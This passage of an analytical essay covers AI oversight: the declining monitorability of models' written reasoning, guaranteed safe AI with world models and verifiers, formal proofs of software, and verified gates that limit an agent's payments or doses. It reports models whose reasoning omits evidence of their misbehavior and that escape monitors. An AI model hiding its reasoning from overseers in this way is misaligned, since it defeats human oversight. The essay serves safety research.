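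A model that misbehaves less may need less monitoring, and Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each changes. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and monitors catch 90% of those cases, 0.1% of tasks involve unnoticed misbehavior. If its successor misbehaves in 0.5% of tasks but monitors catch only 60% of those cases, unnoticed misbehavior doubles to 0.2% of tasks. People would also be less sure of the 0.5% rate, since they rely partly on the model's written reasoning to measure it.

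The argument that readable reasoning will disappear rests on incentives. Developers want lower perplexity because it makes models better at almost everything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a central measure of a model's intelligence, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki wants developers to share such figures partly to inform common safety standards. But if OpenAI's study is right, lowering perplexity also reduces how much a model needs to write, so developers could end up with opaque models without wanting them.

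*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. The post predicts that within a year, monitoring of written reasoning will very likely be unable to do the job now expected of it, and sees no promising backup plan. The predicted decline is well supported, but the one-year timeline is a guess. Agents now take on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and these tasks still require far more consecutive steps than models can manage without writing. The harder problem is that a harmful decision within a long task may need only a few steps, and the results on medical diagnosis show how easily written reasoning can omit an influence that brief.

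Developers can partly counteract the trend by training for readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that its method largely restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including models trained under pressure from a monitor. The method also made the behavior of ordinary models easier to predict on three benchmarks. It rewards text that helps a reader predict what the model will do, whereas the penalty in Google's run punished suspicious words. But a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing keeps that ability after this training, so nobody can prove that its reasons are in the text.

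To make models need written reasoning again, a developer would have to give up looped layers or better pretraining, while its competitors might not. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper with Korbak, has warned of a race into unmonitorability. Developers would give up less by reporting how much their models can do without writing. The paper asked for such reports, and Constantin notes that the EU's code of practice already calls for filing them with the European AI Office. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how models' ability to work without writing changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

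## Checking a general agent against a coarse model of the world

A developer who can't read a model's reasons can still check what it proposes to do. The agent then keeps its detailed input, and only the checker works with a coarse picture of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for AI systems in general. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

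- A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of an action.
- A safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which results are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI system, or a single plan it has produced, meets the specification in the model. If no proof is available, it may instead give an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system plans how much water a dam releases each day, and the water level must stay below 50 meters. The level is now between 46 and 47 meters, rain will add between 0 and 4 meters, and the planned release will lower it by 2. By evening the level will be between 46 + 0 − 2 = 44 and 47 + 4 − 2 = 49 meters, so the plan passes. We can check this without knowing anything about the network that wrote the plan.

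### What the coarse model leaves out

That proof uses only daily totals. If all the rain falls in the morning and the release happens in the afternoon, the level can reach 51 meters at noon. The model has no state for noon, so the verifier can't find the problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues' strictest kind of world model rules out such gaps because it has to over-approximate everything the real system can do. A sound model of the dam could track the water level by the hour, or it could add the whole day's rain before subtracting any release. The second model is simpler, but this plan would fail under it even on days when the rain is steady.

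A model can also leave out a whole kind of event. If one of the dam's two gates jams, the release lowers the level by only 1 meter, and the level can reach 50. The plan passes a check against a model without jams. If the model includes jams, the operator has to release more water in advance, which wastes water on the many days when both gates work. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general trade-off that a more abstract model may be easier to verify against but less accurate in its predictions.

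Someone also has to build the model. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, but nobody can do that for an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world models as programs that people can read and audit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model from experience and build a symbolic abstraction of it for the verifier, whose error can be measured. Delgrange and colleagues measured such errors for tasks as simple as balancing a pole, and their bounds were too loose to guarantee anything. A learned model of an office or a city would need much tighter bounds.

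### Language models checked state by state

When the world is small and fully known, a checker can analyze a language model's behavior exactly. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, did this for five open models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their tool works as follows:

1. It describes the current state in a prompt and asks the model for an action.
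2. It looks up every state to which that action can lead, and with what probability.
3. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. It passes the resulting graph to a model checker, which computes the exact probability of failure.

In the three tasks, a taxi must not run out of fuel, an agent on a frozen lake must not slip into a hole, and a trader must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of states the policy could reach in brackets. The last row gives the results for small networks trained for each task by reinforcement learning.

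| Policy | Taxi | Frozen lake | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 0% (6) | 98% (17) | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 100% (11) | 97% (17) | 15% (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% (11) | 96% (17) | 0% (48) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0% (11) | 96% (17) | 0% (94) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 100% (11) | 0% (4) | 0% (48) |
| Trained networks | 0% (252) | 18% (14) | 0% (130) |

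Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. The lake has four rows of four squares, and the agent starts in a corner of the top row. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The only way to be certain of avoiding the water while reaching just four squares is to answer "up" every time, which keeps the agent sliding along the top edge. It never reaches the goal, but the specification required only that the agent avoid the water.

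The taxi's prompt is a coarse input. It contains the taxi's position and fuel but not the passenger's location or destination. That is enough for the property about fuel, but a model given this prompt can't plan a delivery.

Each proof also covers only one version of the policy. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always produced the same answer, and the models had no memory of earlier steps. Ordinary agents usually remember earlier steps and run without a fixed seed.

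Time also limits how many states can be checked. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and checking it on the 17 states of the lake took more than four hours. At ten seconds per answer, one machine could cover about three million states in a year. Stronger models would presumably play better, but the number of states would still grow as fast with each added detail.

An agent that edits software has no such list of states. A designer can still label each step in its logs with a symbolic state and count how often one state follows another. Suppose that after an edit, an agent runs the tests 95% of the time and releases the program untested 5% of the time. After a test, it makes another edit half the time and otherwise releases the program. The probability p that it eventually releases untested code then satisfies

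p = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × p,

so p is about 9.5%. This is an estimate from past behavior, and it depends on the labels. "Edit" covers both a corrected typo and a change to the payment code. If the agent skips the tests mostly for typos, 9.5% overstates the danger. If it skips them mostly for large changes made in a hurry, 9.5% understates it.

### Four objections and the replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that verifiers work but doubt that anyone can supply a good enough model and specification. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes this argument in the most detail.

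**Proofs are about symbols.** Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these estimates, perfect software would prevent about 10 of the 50 failures expected in 100 missions, leaving about 40.

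Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Their guarantees can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. A guarantee of 99% would require an ε of about 0.00001, which can only be established by observing the world. The guarantee can't be more reliable than the estimate of ε, so much of Dickson's point still holds.

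**Harm is hard to define.** Even "misinformation" has no clear boundary, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and they warn that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for it. They cite existing attempts to define harm formally, but their more practical answer is to specify something narrower.

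DNA synthesis shows how much a coarse model helps. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that biologists don't even know what much of the RNA in humans does. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much easier goal, building machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine can compare each order with a list instead of simulating a body, but it would miss a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

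**Physics and people are too complex to model.** In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of which are more complicated.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can allow for everything people might do, so it doesn't have to predict what they will do. The verifier then checks the plan against each possibility. Suppose a household robot needs half a second to stop, and people move at up to 2 meters a second. If the robot always stays more than 1 meter plus its own stopping distance from a person, it will stop before they can touch, whatever the person intends.

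This method doesn't work for a chatbot. A person might do anything after reading an answer, including something terrible, so a verifier that allowed for every reaction would reject every answer. For the verifier to accept any answer, the designer has to decide which reactions are plausible, and that requires the detailed model of people that the method was supposed to avoid.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can become dangerous, since a system has to predict the world well to carry out complicated plans. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. The attacker's model could also consist of network parameters that nobody can audit.

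**The state of the world is never fully known.** Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

A verifier doesn't always need the exact state, however. In the dam example, it only needed to know that the level was between 46 and 47 meters. Starting from a set of possible states works well when the controller can keep the set small, as a dam operator can by measuring the level every hour. It works badly when small differences grow quickly, as in weather or a conversation, because the set soon contains both good and bad outcomes.

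Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't tell. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that reveals tampering, which might work for a DNA synthesizer that inspectors can visit.

### Where the British program stands

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million program that Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that the agency also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which allows only actions that a verifier has approved.

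The program has since narrowed its goals. Ammann, who now directs it, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA had reserved £18 million for training specialized AI models to use its verification tools, but general models improved so fast that it moved the money to the tools themselves. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected.

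The agency also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The first-round projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue. The program is due to end in late 2027.

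ARIA attributes its change of focus to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. But the new focus is software, where even Dickson expects formal verification to be useful. Ammann also cites a good precedent, an American military program in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

### When proofs become cheap

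Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

These libraries already had fuzz tests, which run the code on many generated inputs and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that an automatic procedure turned the tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to a certain size causes a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes.

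Nobody has to read those lines. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. The same approach works in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

The library proofs did not require coarsening the inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the input size limit as 64 megabytes, and the number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover them all because it relies on the program's structure. For example, if a loop reads a file byte by byte and stops at the end, proving that each step keeps the position inside the file covers every possible file.

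A trained network rarely has such a structure, so there may be no short proof that it always acts safely. Often that claim is false, and then even the best prover can't prove it. When Claude found a bug in a library, it could change the faulty lines and try again, but a network has no faulty lines to change.

The specification was also unusually simple. According to EconoTimes, the proofs cover crashes, memory errors and failed assertions within a model of one type of processor and of Linux. Assertions are conditions that the programmers wrote into the code. These failures have exact definitions because people designed the processor and the operating system to follow written rules. A library could still pass and compute the wrong answer.

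Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving but much less with modeling and specification, and so far this looks right. Making proofs easy to produce removes one of the three difficulties of guaranteed safe AI. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", as Ammann puts it.

### Proving the gate instead of the agent

Proofs that take little work can still make agents safer, because an agent's actions usually pass through ordinary code. Suppose an agent may spend up to £500 a day. A gate allows a payment only if the amount is positive and no larger than 500 minus the day's total so far. The total starts at 0, and no approved payment can take it above 500, so it stays within the limit after any sequence of requests. The proof covers every amount the computer can represent, so it doesn't require rounding amounts or restricting them to a short list.

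The gate's code has to be right, though. If it adds the new amount to the total before comparing, a huge request can make the sum too large for the computer's number format. The sum may then wrap around to a negative number, and the gate would approve the payment. A machine-checked proof of the compiled program would catch this, and proofs could also catch mistakes like the labeling error in CaMeL's interpreter.

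Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that have simple specifications, such as logins and DNA synthesis. Payments and many medical devices are similar:

| Task | What a gate can enforce | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | A daily limit and approved recipients | Whether an invoice is genuine |
| Access rights | No login without valid credentials | What the agent does with files it may read |
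| DNA synthesis | No sequence from a list of pathogens | Harmful sequences that aren't on the list |
| Drug pump | A maximum dose per hour | Whether the patient needs the drug |

In each case, the action already has a few fields with fixed meanings, because a bank or a pump accepts nothing else. The agent can read any amount of raw text before it decides, so the gate reduces its capability only a little. A designer can add typed fields to the input where a stranger's text might influence which of the allowed actions the agent takes.

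Software and mathematics also suit formal checking, although the details matter in both. An agent that translates a program from one language to another needs to see the whole program, but its output is a formal object, so a verifier can check that the new program does the same thing as the old one. The agent's reasoning can stay unreadable because the proof is about the program it delivers.

Medical advice, negotiation and most research have neither a short list of actions nor a formal test of the result. A patient may mention a symptom that no form has a field for, and a good doctor changes the diagnosis in response. An AI system given only the form would miss the symptom, and a verifier using the same form would not detect the error. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but doubts that it can replace generally capable AI, because a developer who offered only verified tools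 would lose to competitors. A hospital could still let an agent read the whole conversation and write its advice freely, while a verified gate limits the doses it can order.
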